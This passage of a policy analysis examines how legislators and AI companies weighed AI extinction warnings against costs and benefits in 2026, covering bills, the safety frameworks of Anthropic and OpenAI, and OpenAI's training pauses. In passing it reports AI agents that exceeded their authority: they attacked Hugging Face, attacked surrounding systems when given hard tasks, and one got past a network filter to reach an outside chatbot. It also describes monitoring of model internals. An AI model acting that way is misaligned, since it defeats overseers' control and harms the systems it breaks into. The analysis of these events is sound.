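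| Bill | What developers would have to do | What the government could stop | Sponsors |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Keep the ability to shut systems down; report incidents within 15 days | A running system | Both parties |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Admit government evaluators; meet federal safety standards | Release of a dangerous model; growth in capabilities beyond a set rate | Both parties |
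| MONITOR Act | Get approval before releasing an advanced model | Release without approval | Democrat |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Undergo independent evaluation, without binding federal safety standards | A dangerous model | Democrat |

The SAFE AI Act is the first to deal directly with the pace of development, and could in effect allow the government to ban fully automated AI research. Yet most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months, a long delay for a response to an emergency. The Kill Switch Act might not have covered the attack that prompted it, because it excludes incidents during structured testing and applies only to systems that companies offer to others. The agents in the July attack were running in a test and used a model OpenAI had not released.

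Congress has not yet had to estimate what any of these bills would cost. If a committee approves one, the Unfunded Mandates Reform Act of 1995 will generally require the Congressional Budget Office to estimate its cost to private companies when that cost is above roughly $200 million a year. The law exempts provisions that are necessary for national security, and emergency legislation that both the president and Congress designate as such. A bill whose sponsors present AI as a threat to the nation could therefore go without an estimate.

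Inquiries moved faster than legislation. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, opened one into OpenAI in September over the Hugging Face attack, and Democrats promised more after winning both chambers in the November elections. But the hearings at which Huang appeared before Congress in early December were about a suspected Chinese agent and the possible diversion of Nvidia's chips to China. The parties came together more quickly over the suspected spy than they had over the 700 disobedient agents. The leaders of both parties in the House supported adding chip restrictions to the annual defence bill, whereas the SAFE AI Act had only one Republican backer.

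### Britain and China

Britain had been early to treat advanced AI as a possible catastrophe. In November 2023 it hosted a summit at Bletchley Park, where 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The government founded an AI Safety Institute the same month. In February 2025 ministers renamed it the AI Security Institute and said it would focus on weapons, cyberattacks and crime, not freedom of speech or bias.

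The institute gained a team on criminal misuse along with its new name, but no power to block a model. The Labour Party had promised in 2024 to introduce binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful models, but the government's *Artificial intelligence update* of 7 September 2026 listed no bill to do so. A week later Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a broad AI law and a single regulator, citing dangers to human rights. More security language did not bring stricter regulation in Britain. The institute does have money to find out what models can do. Its budget is about eight times that of the American centre.

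Chinese officials speak more favourably of regulation than Trump does. Xi urged strong oversight of AI at a conference in Shanghai in 2026, though he remained enthusiastic about its progress. In September China's ambassador to the United Nations, Fu Cong, asked the Security Council for "a consensus-based global governance framework". According to The Conversation's article, Beijing appears to see unregulated AI as a common threat rather than a race.

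That interpretation may be too generous, because a country that is behind benefits if the leading country accepts limits, and neither official's reported remarks commit China to slowing its own companies. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described the September talks on AI as part of consultations on trade and the economy. This is the language of ordinary politics, or at most of risk management, and it would be hard to justify exceptional measures with it.

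### Who accepted the claim

Part of the American audience accepted that AI threatens human survival. Senator Bernie Sanders said in early December that AI development should be considered a national emergency, and has proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence. Representative Yassamin Ansari called for an urgent pause. Polls found wide public support for slower development, although people can want that because they worry about jobs or data centres, without expecting extinction.

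The president did not accept it, and he controls most of the powers that a government would use in an emergency. Former officials told Sanger and Volz that some people in the administration wanted to do more about safety but were afraid to get ahead of him. From January a Democratic Congress could pass a bill without his agreement only by overriding a veto, which takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber. Democrats would hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, so if every member voted, they would need up to 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate to join them.

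By early December, no government had taken an exceptional measure on the grounds that AI might end humanity. Companies had paused some of their own work, and legislators had written bills. In terms of securitisation theory, there had been many securitising moves on humanity's behalf, but none of these had led to securitisation. The American controls on access to models were based on a narrower fear about cyber security, and in December Hashim and colleagues still described pre-release approval as the administration's current approach.

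The president's strong views may explain much of this, and another president might have responded to the same warnings with a moratorium. The break-ins, the warnings, an election and the Nvidia scandal all came within five months, so nobody can isolate the effect of the word "extinction". The secret vetting framework may contain a careful comparison of costs and benefits. Clayton's report is due around the start of February 2027. If he publishes it, it should be better evidence of how the administration weighs the risks against the opportunities.

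## How AI companies weigh danger against benefit

Some AI companies whose heads had warned of extinction paused parts of their own work in 2026. If fear of extinction changes how a company treats costs and benefits, it should show in these companies' own safety policies and in what they did when following those policies became expensive.

### Fixed limits and balancing tests

A company can set a threshold in advance. Once a model can do a particular dangerous thing, the company must put certain safeguards in place before going further, however useful the model is. Alternatively, it can apply a balancing test, comparing the remaining danger with the benefits of releasing the model. The US rules for nuclear reactors combine the two approaches.

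Suppose a company's new model could guide a novice through making a known pathogen. The company has a filter that blocks most such requests, and a better one would take four months to build. If the company's policy requires the better filter, it has to delay the release, even though hospitals could have used the model to diagnose patients in the meantime. Under a balancing test, the company could release the model now if it judged that four months of better diagnoses outweighed the danger from the requests that get through. It might also make what companies call a marginal risk argument, that a rival's model already gives the same help, so its own release would add little danger.

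A fixed threshold is a company's version of the lexical ranking that securitisation theory leads us to expect. A balancing test is not necessarily laxer. At the value used earlier for American lives, a release that raised the chance of extinction by 1 in 100,000 would cause $44 billion in expected harm, so the model would pass only if its benefits were larger. A policy of fixed thresholds might let the same model through if nobody had written a threshold for that danger. The result of a balancing test depends heavily on whose benefits the company counts, because the company keeps the revenue from a release but bears only a small part of the damage if something goes badly wrong.

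### Anthropic's change of design

Until February 2026 Anthropic's policy was mainly of the first kind. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) was a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that would keep the risks "below acceptable levels". According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research organisation GovAI, the company had promised since the first version in 2023 to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place in time. But in a footnote to the later versions, Anthropic reserved the right to lower its safeguards if a rival had crossed the same threshold without equivalent ones.

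The third version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect in February 2026, made competition the basis of the whole policy. The July revision (2026) describes the company's aim as making sure "that the benefits of our models exceed their costs" for the world at large. Anthropic now separates its own plans from its stricter recommendations for the industry, which it does not promise to follow if other developers do not. It argues that if one developer paused while others carried on with weak protections, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research.

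This is Aschenbrenner's argument for a national lead, applied to a company, and it gives rivals the same reason to keep going. Anthropic also writes that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen", so it gave up a firm promise because of a problem it expected to face later.

Every three to six months, Anthropic has to publish a report on the risks of its models and explain whether it thinks the benefits justify them and, if so, why. When the danger from the industry as a whole is high and Anthropic relies on a marginal risk argument, it must also compare its safeguards with those of its competitors, set out the benefits of continuing, and describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. The chief executive and a designated safety officer normally make the final decision. If the marginal risk argument plays a major part, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must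 also approve the report. The trust has no financial stake in the company and helps choose its directors.

As written, Anthropic's policy calls for a more explicit weighing of benefits than the Commerce Department carried out when it proposed its reporting rule. But the policy does not require Anthropic to quantify the benefits or to use a particular method of comparing them with the risks. One benefit Anthropic may count is its own ability to contribute to safety research and policy. That ability depends on staying at the frontier, which depends on selling models, so a commercial advantage can count as a benefit to the world.

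Anthropic keeps some fixed commitments in an appendix, and each depends on what its rivals are doing. They concern "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines as those that could replace all its researchers at a competitive cost, or that have helped to double the speed of AI progress.

- If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The duty ends if it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
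- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has good safeguards, it will match or exceed them, and delay if necessary.
- If one competitor adopts a much better safeguard at a cost Anthropic could also bear, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay. This commitment isn't limited to highly capable models.

None of these commitments to delay covers what people usually mean by a race, in which several companies are close together and at least one is careless. Anthropic writes that it would "strongly consider" pausing even then, and stressed in a note on an April revision that it remained free to do so (Anthropic, 2026). That is much weaker than the promise to pause that made its earlier policy a fixed limit.

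### OpenAI's thresholds

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is closer to the fixed design. It covers three kinds of ability: help with biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI that improves itself. A model that reaches the "High" level needs safeguards before release. One that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development, and OpenAI is supposed to "halt further development" until it has specified those safeguards. The model's benefits are not part of this test. Disruption to work has a smaller role, since the company's Safety Advisory Group tries to recommend measures that minimise it while still reducing the risk enough.

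If another developer releases a model at one of these levels without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may weaken its own safeguards only if it rigorously confirms what the rival has done, judges that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, admits the change publicly, and remains more protective than the rival. Fortune (2025) summarised this clause by saying that OpenAI would consider releasing a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one. That makes the clause sound looser than it is, because OpenAI must keep some safeguards. Even when OpenAI does not invoke the clause, its advisory group considers the danger from other companies' models when deciding whether OpenAI's safeguards are sufficient.

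Marginal risk arguments can be correct for each company and still produce a bad result. If one firm's model creates a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of a devastating attack, a second model with the same abilities might raise the chance only to 1.1 in 1,000, because few attackers need both. The second and third firms can each reasonably call their contribution small, even though the first release lowered the standard for everyone. OpenAI's last condition limits how far standards can fall, but a company can easily be more protective than one with no safeguards.

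### Google DeepMind and the European code

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also uses thresholds, which it calls critical capability levels. In the 2025 versions, a model that reaches one can go on general release only after a governance body in the company accepts a safety case, a structured argument that the safeguards are adequate. Google DeepMind acknowledged in the first version, in 2024, that stronger safeguards could slow innovation and restrict access, and that it had to find the right balance. In February 2025 it added that its adoption of some measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. All three companies therefore allow competition to influence their decisions, though only Anthropic makes a comparison of risks and benefits a regular part of the decision.

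The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is stricter on this point. Its chapter on safety and security gives developers one way to meet the AI Act's duties for models with systemic risk. A company that signs must define in advance which levels of risk it considers acceptable, mostly in terms of what a model can do, and add a safety margin. It may continue to develop or sell a model only if every systemic risk is acceptable. Otherwise it must add safeguards, or restrict or withhold the model. The drafters invoked the precautionary principle, and the criteria for accepting a risk don't include a model's benefits.

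OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the company's public summary of how it meets the code and California's SB 53, follows this pattern. Its rules for accepting a risk refer to the scale and probability of harm, the safeguards and a safety margin, but don't mention benefits or competitors. As an example of a margin, OpenAI says it has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it couldn't rule this out. The framework also defines severe harm more broadly than the older *Preparedness Framework*. It includes incidents with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, while the older definition starts at thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

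A model on sale in Europe may therefore have to pass two different tests. Anthropic could conclude under its own policy that a model's benefits justify its risks, and still have to show under the code that the risks are acceptable without counting the benefits. The difference may be small in practice, because each company chooses its own levels of acceptable risk, and one that expects large benefits from a model may be tempted to set them a little higher.

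### What companies stopped in 2026

The events of 2026 put these policies under pressure. The table lists four decisions by OpenAI, which published the most about its reasons.

| Decision | Main reason given | What OpenAI published about the cost | What it gave up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause in training, announced on 18 August | The July attack on Hugging Face, and signs that the Astra model might be Critical at hacking | "Great cost and delays"; monitoring adds about 20% to the computing it covers | Two weeks of training on models meant for release; its largest training run, until 28 August |
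| Limits on Astra's hacking features, September | Astra had reached Critical | Interruptions to legitimate work, without a figure | Some use by people who defend computer systems |
| Second pause in training, September | An agent in training had got past a network filter and queried an outside chatbot | Slower releases | Training time on its most capable models |
| Holding back GPT-6.1 Astra | More time needed to meet its safety standards | Slower releases | A release planned for October |

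#### The August pause

The training that OpenAI paused was reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company used the pause to isolate its research systems and extend its monitoring. Automated detectors now inspect a model's internal activity as it works and pass anything suspicious to more thorough checks. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that a high-priority alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity.

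The 20 per cent figure for monitoring is the most useful one the companies' documents give for the cost of a safeguard. A company that spent $1 billion a year on computing would pay about $200 million more to monitor it. By the earlier break-even method, the monitoring would be worth that much if it prevented 15 deaths a year, or cut the yearly chance that AI kills everyone in the United States by 1 in 22 million. That would be cheap on almost any of the forecasts in the earlier table. OpenAI made no such comparison and published no monetary estimate of the pause's cost.

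The pause also shows how a fixed limit works in practice. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company couldn't rule out that Astra had reached Critical. OpenAI's framework requires it to stop developing a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards. In 2025 the company had written that it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI was still rewriting the framework eleven days after the announcement. Many Astra workloads were on hold, but those that met the new security requirements continued. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that the model was Critical and declared its safeguards sufficient, and OpenAI released the model two days later.

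Only 27 days passed between the first announcement and the release. The release did not clearly breach the policy, which required a halt only until OpenAI had specified the safeguards. But OpenAI both writes the specification and judges whether it has met it, so the halt can end as soon as the company is satisfied. To its credit, OpenAI delayed parts of its work at some expense before it was certain that Astra had crossed the threshold.

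#### The limits on Astra's cyber features

OpenAI chose a compromise between releasing Astra in full and withholding it. Most users got the model with its hacking abilities restricted, while a small group of testers got advanced access, which OpenAI planned to extend to more people working on defence. In OpenAI's own tests, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests that tried to trick it into giving forbidden help, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model.

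When AI companies refuse to help attackers find flaws in software, they also refuse some defenders, who need the same help. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged that the limits would prevent agencies and businesses from doing some legitimate work on their vulnerabilities. The company also warned that its checks might interrupt tasks unrelated to security. This is the clearest case in these documents of a company naming a benefit that a safeguard would take away.

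It did not estimate the size of the loss, which would have been useful because both sides of this trade-off can be counted in attacks. If the restrictions stop ten attacks but leave hospitals open to twelve that a defender would have prevented, they do more harm than good. A company can get some idea of the loss from its own records by counting how often its filters block customers it has already checked.

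#### The later pauses

OpenAI's September pause followed a much smaller incident than the July attack. After one agent reached an outside chatbot, the company stopped the training run involved, and by 25 September it had paused all other training, testing and use of its most capable models with tools. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to the summer incidents in which agents had probed US government websites. In either case, the harm was minor, which suggests that OpenAI was acting on what the incidents revealed about its controls.

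Holding back GPT-6.1 Astra was probably a larger commercial sacrifice for OpenAI, because the model was close to release. In late September the *Wall Street Journal* reported that in internal tests the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, cites it as an example of a model the company holds back when it needs more time. The paper says that OpenAI's new requirements, which include safety cases, "slow the pace of model releases" but give the company greater confidence.

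Anthropic also stopped some work. On 31 August, a month after disclosing break-ins by its own models, it reported that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. It lost training time and some information about danger, since such evaluations test how well a model can hack. A careful assessment would weigh that lost information against the safety benefits of the pause in testing.

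### How much outsiders can check

Nearly everything known about these decisions comes from the companies that made them. They choose which tests to describe and when, and their internal discussions are not public. For example, OpenAI tested whether Astra would attack surrounding systems when it faced very hard tasks, as the agents did in July. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do this in 56 per cent of tests and Astra in none. That is encouraging, but OpenAI had most reason to train against this failure, so the result is weaker evidence about failures nobody had seen yet.

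Even basic facts about who assesses the risks can be disputed. The *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, the month of the attack. OpenAI replied that the team still existed, according to Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026).

METR's independent investigation of the July attack gave outsiders a detailed account of what the agents did, but it could provide much less information about how managers weighed a release against its risks. Anthropic's policy provides for outside review of its risk reports by people who have no financial interest in the company and may publish their disagreements. But Anthropic is required to arrange a review only when a report covers a highly capable model and leaves out information that an outside researcher would need, or when the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for one. About once a year, Anthropic also commissions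 a check on whether it has followed its procedures, but this does not examine whether its decisions were right.

In September both companies promised to let outside evaluators work inside them. These evaluators could settle some questions that company announcements leave open, such as whether staff had estimated the benefits of a release, whether anyone proposed a longer delay, and whether a rival's launch date came up. How much the public learns will depend on whether the evaluators can publish their findings without the company's consent.

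### Whether fear of catastrophe makes firms stop

This evidence may mean that companies which describe AI as a danger to human survival do stop at fixed limits. Alternatively, they may use such language while still weighing safety against commercial interests in the ordinary way, so that how much safety they can maintain depends on competition.

The policies mostly support the second reading. Anthropic gives "existential threats" as an example of catastrophic risk, whereas OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets its threshold at thousands of deaths or injuries. If existential framing led to fixed limits, Anthropic should have the firmer ones, but it has the more explicit balancing test. Two companies are too few for a general conclusion, and the change in Anthropic's own policy is more informative. Anthropic was warning of catastrophe both before and after it replaced a fixed limit with a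 balancing test in February 2026, so its view of the danger can't easily explain the change, which the company attributes to competition.

The timing allows a less flattering explanation. On 10 February, two weeks before the new policy took effect, Anthropic wrote that it was becoming difficult to rule out that its models had crossed one of the old thresholds, for AI that does AI research. The promise was easy to make while its conditions were remote, and Anthropic dropped it when it might soon have had to keep it. But a company would also discover that its thresholds were hard to measure as its models approached them, and Anthropic complained that the assessments had become more subjective than it would like. Both reasons could have contributed to the decision.

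The companies' conduct supports the first reading more strongly than their policies do. OpenAI stopped valuable work three times in a few months, including a model it had planned to sell. No law forced it to, and nothing in its announcements suggests that it first compared what it would lose by stopping with the expected harm. After the August stop, however, it resumed within weeks under standards it had written itself.

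OpenAI also had sound business reasons to stop. Few firms would let an agent into their systems if it exceeded its authority, and a second attack on another company could have led to lawsuits or new laws. A lift manufacturer would also withdraw a faulty model, though lifts pose no existential threat. The immediate reasons OpenAI gave were break-ins, hacking ability and weak controls, not extinction. Its pauses are better evidence that companies respond to incidents than that they respond to the framing of AI as an existential threat.

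A harder test would come if safety and commercial interest clearly conflicted. If a rival released a model as capable as GPT-6.1 Astra with weaker safeguards, OpenAI's reputation would depend less on holding its own model back, and its framework would allow it to relax its standards. It would have to announce any such change, which would give outsiders a rare chance to see a company loosen its safety limits because of competition.
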